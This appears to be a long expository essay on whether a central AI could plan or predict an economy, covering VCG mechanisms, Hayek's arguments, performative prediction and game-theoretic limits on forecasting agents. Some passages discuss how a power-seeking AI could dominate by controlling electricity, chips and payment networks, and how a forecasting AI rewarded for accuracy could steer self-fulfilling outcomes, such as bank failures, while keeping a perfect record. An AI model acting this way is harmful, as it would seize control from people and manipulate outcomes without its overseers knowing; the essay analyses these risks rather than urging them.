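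If the slots go free to whoever states the highest value, A has an incentive to claim they are worth 50. If the winners must pay whatever they state, B and C will understate their values, since together they need only beat A's 10 and each would like the other to pay most of it. If both say 4, A gets the slots and 3 units of value are lost.

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a solution between 1961 and 1973. Each agent pays the loss that its presence causes the others, which is the highest total value they could have had without it minus the total value they actually get.

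| | Others' best total without this agent | Others' total with this agent present | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| **B** | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| **C** | 10 | 7 | 3 |

B's own bid isn't used to calculate what it pays. If B states any value above 4, it wins the slot, pays 4 and gains 3. If it states less than 4, it loses the slot and gains nothing. Exaggerating could also leave B worse off. If the morning were worth only 3 to B, a bid of 5 would win the slot at a price of 4, for a loss of 1. B can do no better than bid its true value, whatever the other agents report.

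This remedy fails when agents collude. Suppose B and C each state a value of 10. The others' stated total is 10 with or without B, so B pays nothing, and the same is true of C. Even if each slot is really worth only 2 to them, B and C get both, and A loses something worth 10 so that they can have something worth 4. A single agent with two accounts can do this alone, and software can open another account with almost no effort. To prevent this, the central AI would have to know which accounts belong to the same agent.

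The money doesn't balance either. In the supercomputer example, the central AI collects 7 and can't freely refund it, because a refund that depended on an agent's own bid would change which bid pays best. In ordinary trade it has to put money in. If a seller values a machine at 4 and a buyer values it at 10, the rule charges the buyer 4 and pays the seller 10, so the central AI must supply the other 6. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's value is private and either could turn out higher, no scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade, leave both sides free to refuse, and also cover its own costs. This limit is only an expense for a central AI that can tax the agents to cover the shortfall.

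Two other conditions are harder to meet. The central AI must base the payments on the exact best allocation, because agents may gain by lying if it can find only a good approximation. Every agent must also know what it wants. No payment could have made the agents in Anthropic's book market report preferences they didn't know.

### Skills that nobody can write down

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture translated into English, Hayek (2002) said that people mostly could not describe their most useful skills in detail or report them to a government agency. These skills consist largely of an ability to notice certain conditions, which people can use only when prices show them what others want. For example, an experienced estate agent may sense that a buyer is about to walk away without being able to name the signs, so a planner's questionnaire would not capture that skill.

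For AI agents this limit is weaker. An AI may be just as unable to explain why it distrusts a particular supplier, but whatever it has learned is stored in files that someone can copy. A central AI that runs a copy can see which suppliers it avoids without needing an explanation. The limit returns when the agent's owner refuses to hand over the copy, or when the skill belongs to a person. (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI may turn much of that human knowledge into data as well.)

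### Facts that do not exist until someone acts

In the 1968 lecture, Hayek also made the bolder claim that economic competition is worth its considerable cost only because its results are unpredictable, just as nobody would hold a race if everyone knew who would win. He said that economists who start from a given list of scarce goods assume they already know what competition is supposed to reveal, including which things are goods and how much they are worth.

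This limit would remain even if every agent sent the central AI a complete copy of its memory. The central AI would know everything that anyone knows, including how every café in the city is doing. It still might not know whether people would come to a new kind of café in a district that has never had one, because that fact is in nobody's memory. The customers themselves may not know until they walk past it.

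The central AI could respond by opening a few trial cafés. Learning by experiment doesn't obviously require rival owners, and a planner that can run a thousand trials at once may learn faster than a market. Hayek answered that a single organisation's decisions can draw only on its managers' knowledge, so an idea they think foolish never gets a trial. A central AI could fund agents to try ideas it considers foolish, but it would then be relying on something close to competition. The argument survives only as a limit on prediction. The central AI may have to wait for the trial like everyone else, though it can still choose which trials to fund and which successes to copy.

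Inventions are the clearest case because, as the philosopher Karl Popper argued, anyone who predicts next year's invention in full detail has already invented it. A central AI far ahead of the other agents might make their inventions before they did, but it could not know its own discoveries before making them.

It is hard to measure how much an economy would lose without competition. Hayek admitted that nobody can test the theory of competition in the cases that matter, because an observer who doesn't know what there was to discover can't tell how much competition missed. He relied instead on history, which he thought showed that societies with competition discover more. The planners in that history were humans with paper records, so it is weak evidence about a central AI.

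### Patterns without particulars

Hayek's fourth claim comes from his 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*. He argued that when many different elements affect one another, a theory can make only "pattern predictions", which describe the kind of order that will appear but not the particular events. For example, an economist can predict that a rent ceiling far below the market level will produce queues and side payments, but not who will end up in which flat.

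*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of Hayek's method, distinguishes two possible reasons for the limit. The data problem is that nobody can collect all the facts a detailed forecast would need. The theory problem is that the model may leave out something important, so that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. More sensors would help a central AI only with the data problem. The AI might solve the theory problem by thinking harder, and Hayek's argument does not show that it is permanent.

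Hayek also thought that national output stays steady because people keep it steady, with one supplier stepping in at once when another fails to deliver. He denied that it is steady because independent choices average out, which is what makes the share of agents choosing one of two hotels predictable. If he is right, a central AI that overrode those suppliers could disrupt the totals it had learned to predict.

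The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies this argument to AI in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024). He argues that no AI could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data, not to randomness, and says the same of coin tosses. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, his main evidence is a contest in which 160 teams used machine learning and years of records to predict how the lives of families with unmarried parents would turn out. The models did "only slightly better" than chance.

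The contest took place in 2017. When its organisers published the results in 2020, they made a somewhat different comparison and found that the best entries barely beat a simple model that used four facts about each family. This suggests that the records lacked the information needed for better predictions, as Sunstein's argument requires. But surveys of human families leave out nearly everything that happens in those families, while AI agents can log every message they send. The contest shows how little can be predicted from thin data, but the data about a society of AIs may not be thin.

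Sunstein concedes that an AI might predict even the most complex events if it could "know everything about everything", though he thinks nobody could collect or process that much data. He also accepts that a powerful AI with a rich dataset might give accurate probability ranges, and that these may narrow as AI improves, though he expects them to stay too wide to be useful for some problems. Such ranges may be enough for coarse prediction.

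### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A stricter limit comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a market can imitate any program, there must also be questions about the market that no algorithm can always answer correctly.

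*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves that no algorithm, however powerful the machine that runs it, can always tell whether a certain event will ever occur in a series of prices generated by a rule. For any program, the paper constructs a rule that generates prices in which the event occurs only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether the event would occur would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

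The argument's weakness is that it applies only to whether the event will ever occur. A forecaster that has the rule can find out whether the event occurs in the first million trading days by running the rule for a million steps. But it cannot work out in advance how many steps would settle whether the event ever occurs. Among programs of a given length that eventually stop, the longest running time grows with that length faster than any function an algorithm can compute, so no formula gives, for every length, a time after which a program still running will never stop.

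Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026), in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, hope to prove something similar about planning itself. They restate Mises's theory of human action in formal logic and prove from axioms about time, choice, preference and scarcity that every choice has an opportunity cost. By adding five premises that Mises left unstated, they also prove that each extra unit of a good serves a less urgent want than the one before. A model of Robinson Crusoe's island, verified with the proof-checking program Lean, satisfies all the basic axioms, so they don't contradict one another.

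None of the theorems they prove concerns a planner. The planner's decision problem, which they call CALC, asks whether an economy has a feasible allocation that achieves a chosen target. They announce that CALC is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, but leave the proof to future work. The proof first requires new axioms about production. They would then build a model economy for every program and input, so that an algorithm for CALC would also solve the halting problem.

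Even a finished proof would have little bearing on any one planner. It would show that no single algorithm works for every economy the axioms allow, including economies contrived to imitate programs, and the axioms set no time limit. A planner with one actual economy, a ten-year horizon and a finite list of options could settle the question by checking every option, though that might take impractically long. Komendarczyk and colleagues say they don't mean to rule out an omniscient planner, and they intend their results to complement the arguments of Mises and Hayek, not replace them.

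### Whether Hayek's argument rules out a dominating AI

Some of Hayek's admirers draw a much stronger conclusion. *Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that a superintelligent AI could never enslave or destroy humanity because nobody can gather the information produced by millions of separate decisions. It adds that chaos and quantum randomness would prevent even an omniscient AI from predicting the weather two days ahead.

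Weather services have forecast two days ahead quite well for decades. Chaos makes the details of the weather unpredictable after about two weeks, but an AI seeking power could do a lot in that time and then forecast again.

The argument from dispersed knowledge fails for a different reason. Hayek was asking whether a central authority could put every resource to its best use, which is much harder than domination. Empires have ruled provinces without knowing what bread cost there. An AI that controlled the electricity supply, the chip factories and the payment networks could make other agents obey it while wasting resources on a huge scale. The think tank's last argument, that a truly intelligent AI would see that people make poor slaves and prefer to trade with them, is a guess about what the AI would want and doesn't limit what it could do.

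A different argument starts from Hayek's claim, in his 1952 book *The Sensory Order*, that anything that fully explains a system must be more complex than that system. By this reasoning, a brain can't fully explain itself or its equals. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind* credits him with the view that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind, but his reasoning wouldn't stop a much more complex machine from explaining a single brain or AI agent. It might stop the machine from explaining a society that includes the machine itself.

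A central AI in a market can make use of dispersed knowledge without gathering it. It can see the price of tin like any other buyer, and when a mine closes and the price rises, it can use less tin without knowing which mine closed. Hayek himself advised planners to find some way of leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot". A central AI could follow that advice by letting the other agents obtain their own tin, while keeping control of the power stations.

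## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a central AI that had all the information Hayek said it would lack would have to account for the effects of its own forecasts. Reflexivity is the effect of a forecast, or of action based on it, on the thing forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the worry back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can make itself false. For example, when the forecaster announces that the beach rooms will sell out on Thursday, the agents book early and the rooms sell out on Tuesday. If the forecaster announces Tuesday instead, the agents book even earlier, so it seems that the forecaster can never announce the right day.

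### When a forecast can come true

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about commodity prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, showed that a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to a forecast before announcing it, instead of revising the forecast afterward. Suppose a forecaster announces that a share *p* of voters will turn out, and actual turnout is then 0.7 − 0.4*p*, because people who expect a crowd think their own vote matters less. A forecast of 0.7 produces a turnout of 0.42, and a forecast of 0.42 produces 0.532. But a forecast of 0.5 produces 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so it comes true. A forecast that comes true after everyone has reacted to it is called a fixed point.

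The exact formula doesn't matter as long as turnout changes continuously with the forecast, without jumps. Turnout can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so some forecast between 0 and 1 inclusive must equal the turnout that follows it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to any number of quantities that stay within fixed limits. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting lie in making a correct private forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) recounts in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*.

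The proof fails without continuity. Suppose everyone votes if the forecast turnout is below one half, and nobody votes if it is one half or more. Turnout is then 1 after a low forecast and 0 after a high one, so no single-number forecast comes true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses an example of this kind.

A large human population would rarely react so sharply, because people differ. If 10,000 voters each switch at a different forecast, turnout moves in steps of one ten-thousandth, and some forecast will be right to within one step. A society of AIs may react more sharply, since agents that run on the same model could all switch at the same forecast. Institutions can also create jumps. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance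 of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin's public schools, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff and is much higher for students below it than for those above it.

Even if the reaction to a forecast jumps, a forecaster can be right on average by randomising. If it announces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, the average forecast is 0.5. Everyone votes after hearing 0.49 and nobody votes after hearing 0.51, so the average turnout is also 0.5. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, and can do so efficiently. But each forecast in this example is off by 0.51, and a voter who hears "0.49" and knows how the others behave can be sure that everyone will turn out.

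More data can also make a correct forecast harder to find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative. Jordan's result is a problem for a central AI whose main advantage is having more data than anyone else.

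### The El Farol bar

In the economist W. Brian Arthur's 1994 El Farol bar model, 100 people decide separately each week whether to go to a bar, based on how many others they expect to be there. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 come, and otherwise would rather have stayed at home. Any attendance forecast they all believe will be wrong, because all 100 go if it is below 60 and nobody goes if it is 60 or more.

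Arthur gave each simulated person several rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and had them act on whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Attendance soon averaged about 60, though it kept fluctuating and people kept switching rules. An outside forecaster could have predicted the average well and any one week's total roughly, but could hardly have predicted what each person would do.

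A more detailed forecast can succeed where the single number fails. Suppose a central AI publishes a list of the 59 people who will go, and everyone believes it. Each person on the list expects an uncrowded bar and goes. Anyone else who went would be the sixtieth person and make the bar crowded, so the other 41 stay home. The forecast comes true, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such lists, and whoever publishes one decides who gets to enjoy the bar.

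### Finding the fixed point

The 1954 proofs show that a self-fulfilling forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know people's whole reaction to the forecast, including how much they will believe it. If half the voters ignored a turnout forecast of *p* and 70% of that half voted, total turnout would be 0.7 − 0.2*p*, and the self-fulfilling forecast would move from 0.5 to about 0.58.

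A forecaster that doesn't know how people will react to its forecast might publish the last outcome as its next forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react. In the table below, turnout after a forecast of *p* is 0.7 − 0.4*p* for the mild reaction and 1.25 − 1.5*p* for the strong one, kept between 0 and 1. Both reactions have their fixed point at 0.5, and both forecasters start at 0.6.

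| Round | Forecast, mild reaction | Forecast, strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.516 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.494 | 0.163 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 1.000 |

Under the mild reaction, each error is 0.4 times the size of the last, so the forecasts converge to 0.5. Under the strong reaction, each error is 1.5 times the size of the last until the forecasts reach 0 or 1. They then alternate between those two values forever, even though a correct forecast exists.

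Perdomo and colleagues developed this into a general theory of machine learning called performative prediction. A forecaster deploys a model with parameters θ, and people's reactions produce data with a distribution D(θ). A loss function measures how badly the model fits each observation. Retraining means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on the latest data. When the forecast is a single number, this amounts to publishing the last average outcome as the new forecast.

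Three quantities determine whether retraining is sure to settle. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the distribution of the data moves when the parameters change. If the parameters change by a distance *d*, the distribution moves by at most ε*d*, measured by the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. The smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum upward curvature of the loss. When γ is larger, the best parameters shift less when the data change.

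Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round of retraining multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, which retraining on its own results would leave unchanged. If ε is at or above γ/β, retraining can fail to converge. When the loss is half the squared error, β and γ both equal 1, so convergence is guaranteed if ε is below 1. In the turnout examples, ε is 0.4 and 1.5.

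Past the threshold, a different method may still work. For example, a forecaster facing the strong reaction could move its forecast just halfway towards each new outcome, which would take it from 0.6 to 0.475 and then to 0.506. But no such method is known to work in general when a forecast covers many quantities that affect each other. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a nearly stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. It also proves, without relying on unproved assumptions, that a forecaster that can learn only by retraining and looking at the result may need exponentially many rounds. The second result would not apply to a central AI that could inspect how the agents decide, but the first still would.

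Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by setting a weaker requirement. The forecaster may choose at random among the models it has used so far, as long as no single model would have done better on the data those models produced. Common learning methods achieve this however people react. With the voters who do the opposite of the forecast, a forecaster that publishes the average of all past outcomes, instead of the last one, might announce 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, and so on, settling near one half. Turnout still swings between everyone and nobody, so although the forecaster no longer has a reason to change its model, it is no better at predicting what will happen next.

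The threshold also applies to forecasts that give a range instead of a single number. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study forecasts that list a set of possible outcomes and should include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. They measure sensitivity by how much a change of model can alter the probability of any event. The data needed for a given accuracy rises about fourfold at a sensitivity of 0.5 and a hundredfold at 0.9. At 1 or above, no method that learns from a finite amount of data can guarantee the chosen rate in every possible environment unless it lists every outcome, which makes the forecast uninformative. This is a worst-case result, and a forecaster that already knew the reaction to its forecasts would need far less data.

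In a society of AIs, many agents would be forecasting and retraining at once. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, show that stability then depends on which agents affect which others, and how strongly. Suppose a pricing agent shifts by 2 units for every unit that a stock-control agent shifts, while the stock-control agent shifts by only 0.3 in return. A disturbance of 1 in either agent comes back to it as 0.6 and dies out, even though one link is strong. If the return link were 0.8, the disturbance would come back as 1.6 and could grow. Their general test uses the largest eigenvalue of a table of these links, much as Leontief's planner does. Retraining converges if that eigenvalue is below 1. For eigenvalues above 1, they construct cases in which agents with only local information keep losing accuracy however they retrain. A central AI that saw the whole network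 would have an advantage in those cases.

### When the most accurate forecast is false

A stable forecast isn't always a good one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest average loss on the data that results from its own predictions, and a stable model may not be optimal.

Suppose depositors withdraw their money when they expect a bank to fail, so that announcing a chance of failure *p* makes the actual chance 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 50%, but it also has the highest average squared error of any forecast, 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are both false, since the bank then fails 10% and 90% of the time respectively, but each has an average squared error of only 0.1.

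Retraining would lead to the stable point because the sensitivity here, 0.8, is below 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that seek stable points find the worst model whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Perdomo found the same problem with randomised forecasts, which can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them.

This affects how one should train a central AI. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post about an AI that only answers questions, explains that such a system gains points both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. In the bank example, an AI rewarded only for accuracy would give up the honest forecast of 50% and have no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study training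 that ignores the forecast's influence on the outcome. This removes the reward for steering, though it brings back the stable forecast of 50%.

### The Lucas critique

Policy can change people's behaviour even if nobody publishes a forecast. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data may stop holding once a government bases policy on them, because people revise their expectations when policy changes.

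His argument applies to the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what firms and workers expect. For years they expect 2% inflation, and actual inflation varies a little around that. In the records, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A planner who relies on this pattern raises inflation to 6% and expects unemployment of 3%. Unemployment does fall to 3%, but it returns to 5% once people come to expect 6% inflation. The country then has higher inflation than before and no less unemployment.

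Another fifty years of the old records would not have warned the planner, because expectations stayed the same throughout. The planner needed to know how people form expectations. A central AI with copies of the agents could test the new policy on them before adopting it, and might avoid the mistake. Without copies, it would need to work from a theory of the agents' goals or try the policy on a small scale first. The Lucas critique therefore limits what anyone can learn from past records, but it doesn't permanently limit prediction.

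### Keeping the forecast secret

The easiest way to stop people reacting to a forecast is to keep it secret. If a central AI doesn't share its turnout forecast, it only has to predict how many people would vote without knowing the forecast. But to steer with the forecast, the AI has to act on it, and then the forecast again affects the outcome it predicts.

*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) describes what happens when one party makes a forecast and another acts on it. Suppose 50 burglaries will take place next month if the police do nothing. The police chief, who alone sees the forecast, is equally likely to ignore it or to send patrols that prevent one burglary for every one forecast. A forecast of 30 minimizes the average squared error. There will then be either 50 or 20 burglaries, an average of 35, so the forecast is too low on average. A forecast of 33⅓ would be right on average, but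 it would push the two possible outcomes further apart and increase the average squared error. According to the paper, the bias disappears if the forecaster knows exactly how the decision-maker will respond.

A central AI that makes both the forecast and the decision can predict what would follow from each action open to it, then choose the action with the best result. The feedback between forecast and outcome is then an ordinary planning problem, provided the other agents don't react to what they see the AI do.

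Even a secret forecast will often affect other agents, because the forecaster acts on it. An AI that secretly expects beach rooms to sell out and buys fifty of them pushes up the price, and other agents notice. A small buyer might go unnoticed, but a central AI powerful enough to steer a society would find it hard to act unobserved. Secrecy also makes little difference when other agents can compute the forecast themselves. In financial markets, secrecy can be very valuable while it lasts, since returns from a trading pattern tend to fall after somebody publishes it.

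### Choosing which forecast comes true

Some reactions allow more than one forecast to come true. Suppose the bank's depositors withdraw their money if they expect more than half of the others to do so. Then a forecast that nobody will withdraw and a forecast that everybody will would both come true if announced. The reaction jumps at one half, as it did with the contrary voters, but the depositors follow the forecast instead of defying it. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". He finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not.

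An observer who knew the depositors' rule completely but nothing about their expectations could not predict whether the bank would survive. The central AI could, because its own announcement would determine the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to bring about a particular outcome. It also mentions "performative power", a term Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced for a firm's ability to change how people behave by changing its algorithm. The central AI is wrong whichever single number it announces to the contrary voters, but it can be right with either forecast to the depositors. A perfect forecasting record would therefore not reveal that it had been deciding which banks failed.

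That power depends on depositors believing the forecaster. If they trusted a second forecaster just as much, and it announced the opposite, neither announcement would settle what they expected each other to do.

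## Agents that anticipate being predicted

Voters and depositors react to a forecast after they hear it. A more careful agent can work out what a forecaster probably expects and act on that before anyone announces a forecast. This is strategic anticipation, which means choosing an action based on what one expects a predictor or rival to expect.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern illustrated the problem in 1928 with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London by train for Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. As the train pulls out, he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform and assumes Moriarty will hire a faster train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can foresee that and stop at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end.

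Morgenstern used the story again in 1935 to argue that perfect foresight leads to paradox, as Sakai (2021) recounts in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*. The mathematician Eduard Čech then told him about a 1928 paper on games by John von Neumann. Morgenstern and von Neumann later met at Princeton, and in 1944 they published a solution in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* (Carter, 1988) reproduces the payoffs they gave Moriarty, which Holmes wants to minimize.

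| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty gets off at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty scores 100 if he catches Holmes in either place, loses 50 if Holmes reaches the boat, and scores 0 if Holmes survives in Canterbury but is still in England.

Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability *q*. Moriarty then averages 100*q* by going to Dover and −50*q* + 100(1 − *q*), or 100 − 150*q*, by stopping at Canterbury. Holmes wants the larger of these to be as small as possible. One rises with *q* and the other falls, so he does best by making them equal, which happens when 250*q* = 100. He should go to Dover with probability 0.4, and Moriarty then averages 40.

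Moriarty can do the same calculation. If he goes to Dover with probability *m*, he averages 150*m* − 50 when Holmes goes there and 100 − 100*m* when Holmes gets off early. Both averages are 40 when *m* is 0.6. So Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of 40 without predicting what Holmes will do, and Holmes can stop him from averaging more.

Now suppose Moriarty learns that Holmes chooses Dover with probability 0.4 and Canterbury with probability 0.6. Moriarty's average payoff is 100 × 0.4 = 40 if he goes to Dover and 100 − 150 × 0.4 = 40 if he goes to Canterbury, so he gains nothing from knowing exactly how Holmes decides. The knowledge would help him only if Holmes had chosen worse probabilities. If Holmes tossed a fair coin, for example, Moriarty could go to Dover every time and average 50.

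Holmes can still be caught even if he is unpredictable. Moriarty catches him 48% of the time, and Holmes reaches the Continent 16% of the time. In the remaining 36% he is left in Canterbury, which is what happens in the story. Von Neumann and Morgenstern joked in a footnote that Holmes was already 48% dead when his train left London. Carter objects that the odds describe his situation before the journey, and that at the end Holmes is either alive or dead. A central AI in Moriarty's position could state the odds correctly and still not know which station to go to.

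The limit of 40 holds however intelligent Moriarty is, but only if he can't foresee how Holmes's random choice will turn out. If he could, he would score 100 every time. This matters for AI agents because software usually produces "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value called a seed. A central AI with a copy of the agent and its seed could rerun the formula to get the same numbers. An agent can prevent this by using physical noise in its hardware, which can't be copied in advance. A secret seed may also work, but the proofs that nobody can guess the resulting numbers rely on unproved assumptions about computation.

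### An agent that does the opposite

An agent can also defeat a forecaster without any randomness. Suppose someone has a forecasting program, F, that is meant to work on every agent. Given an agent's program and its situation, F eventually answers "Dover" or "Canterbury". Now build a contrary agent, C, that runs F on C's own program, waits for the answer, and goes to the other place. (C can do this because a program can always obtain a full copy of its own text, as the logician Stephen Kleene proved.)

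Suppose a forecaster F is asked whether an agent C will go to Dover or Canterbury, and C goes to whichever one F does not name. If F never answers, it has made no forecast. F is therefore never right about C, however cleverly its designers built it. This is a diagonal argument, the method Turing used on the halting problem.

The argument shows that every forecaster fails on some agent, but for any deterministic agent there is still a forecaster that predicts it correctly. A second program, G, could run C, record what it does, and predict it correctly every time. G would in turn fail on a different agent that is contrary to G.

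C also needs several things that a real agent may lack. It needs access either to the forecast or to F and the data F uses. It needs enough time to finish running F before it has to act, and a reason to defy the forecast.

A faster forecaster takes away the second of these. Suppose agents must choose within a billion steps of computation, while F can take a trillion. F can then run any agent for its full billion steps and see what it does. C would still be waiting for F's answer when its time ran out, and would have to fall back on some default, which F would see as well. Two agents of equal speed can't both do this, since each would have to simulate the other simulating it. (Running every agent in a large society would also cost far more than running one.)

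Hiding the forecast also works, provided the agent cannot reconstruct it. If an agent always defies the forecast it hears, the central AI can easily steer it by choosing which forecast to show. For example, if the central AI wants C in Canterbury, it can show C a forecast of "Dover" while privately expecting Canterbury.

Kuniavsky (2012), in *Mechanisms and Behavior Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion for agents that only want their best reply. He proves that no method can always finish, always give each agent its best action, and be known to the agents. His proof uses two sellers who must charge strictly more than a fixed minimum, so there is no lowest price and each can always undercut the other. The example is therefore weak evidence about real markets, because if prices had to be in whole cents, the sellers would have finitely many choices, and every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

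### Who would want to be contrary

Many agents have no reason to defy a forecast. In the pricing game with payoffs of 10, 14, 4 and 6, a seller that hears "you will charge the low price" still earns more by charging it. An assistant that wants a beach room for its user won't give the room up to prove a forecaster wrong. Some agents want others to predict them correctly, as drivers do when they choose a side of the road.

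Agents have a motive to defy prediction when someone will use the forecast against them. A tax evader wants to act in ways the inspector doesn't expect, and a bidder doesn't want the seller to know its highest price. The number of agents that try to defy prediction therefore depends partly on what the central AI does with its forecasts. Few will object if it uses them to deliver electricity where agents will need it, but nearly all have something to gain by misleading it if it uses them to charge each agent the most that agent would pay.

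Competition among predictors can also make a group less predictable, even when no agent is trying to defy predictions. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* simulated agents that competed for a resource and acted on their predictions of the future. Even a little foresight made the group unlikely to settle down. Predictive agents did better than simpler ones when they were a small minority, but when most agents were predictive, those with more foresight got less of the resource. These results come from one simulated model, though the paper predicts the same instability wherever predictors with conflicting interests strongly affect each other.

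### Learning to predict a rival

Moriarty had only one chance, while agents in an economy meet repeatedly and can learn from each other's past actions. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such learning can succeed. In their model, players repeat the same game forever and see every move. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the strategies the others might be using, updates those beliefs by the rules of probability, and always chooses what is best given its beliefs.

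The theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. If they do, every player's predictions become accurate, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A player can learn to predict a rival even if it starts by giving the rival's true strategy a tiny probability. Suppose that probability is one in a million and the strategy involves no randomness. Each time the rival makes a move that the player gave a probability of one half or less, the player's probability for the whole record of moves falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below one in a million, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. Twenty halvings would take it lower, so such surprises can happen at most 19 times.

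The difficulty is finding beliefs that contain the truth for everyone at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case that fits the pricing game. Each seller believes that the other will charge the high price until some planned date or until someone cuts, whichever comes first, and the low price from then on. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, because a seller should cut just before it expects the other to and gains nothing by returning to the high price afterwards. Both sellers' beliefs therefore contain the truth, and eventually either both charge the high price forever or both charge the low price forever.

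This breaks down easily if the sellers also think tit for tat possible, the strategy of starting with the high price and then copying the rival's last move. Their best replies may then no longer be among the strategies they consider, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the difficulty is general in games like matching pennies. In that game, players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Nachbar showed that no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once. The players must be able to learn to predict the strategies in the set, and the set must contain a nearly best reply for each player. It must also include simple variants of its members, such as one that swaps heads and tails. Finally, for every randomising strategy, it must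 contain a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomising one might well make.

The core of the conflict is again the diagonal argument. Suppose A's best reply is a deterministic strategy in the set. A strategy for B that always shows the opposite of A's choice is a simple variant of A's strategy, so it is also in the set, and A must be able to learn to predict it. But once A has learned to predict it, A would do better to match it than to keep losing every round, so the original strategy was not a best reply.

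In an example from Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), two players each think the other is tossing a biased coin and try to learn the bias. But once a player has an estimate, it does best by choosing heads or tails with certainty, depending on the estimate. So neither player is tossing a coin, and each is doing something the other has ruled out.

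### Tastes that nobody else knows

Foster and Young went further and proved an impossibility result that doesn't depend on what the players believe at the start or how they learn. They replaced the money in matching pennies with prizes. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B either a Coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows how much it likes each outcome, but not how much the other player likes it.

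If two players care only about the current round and each knows for certain what the other is about to do, the one about to lose will change its move. So both can predict well only if at least one chooses at random and the other knows roughly the odds of each move.

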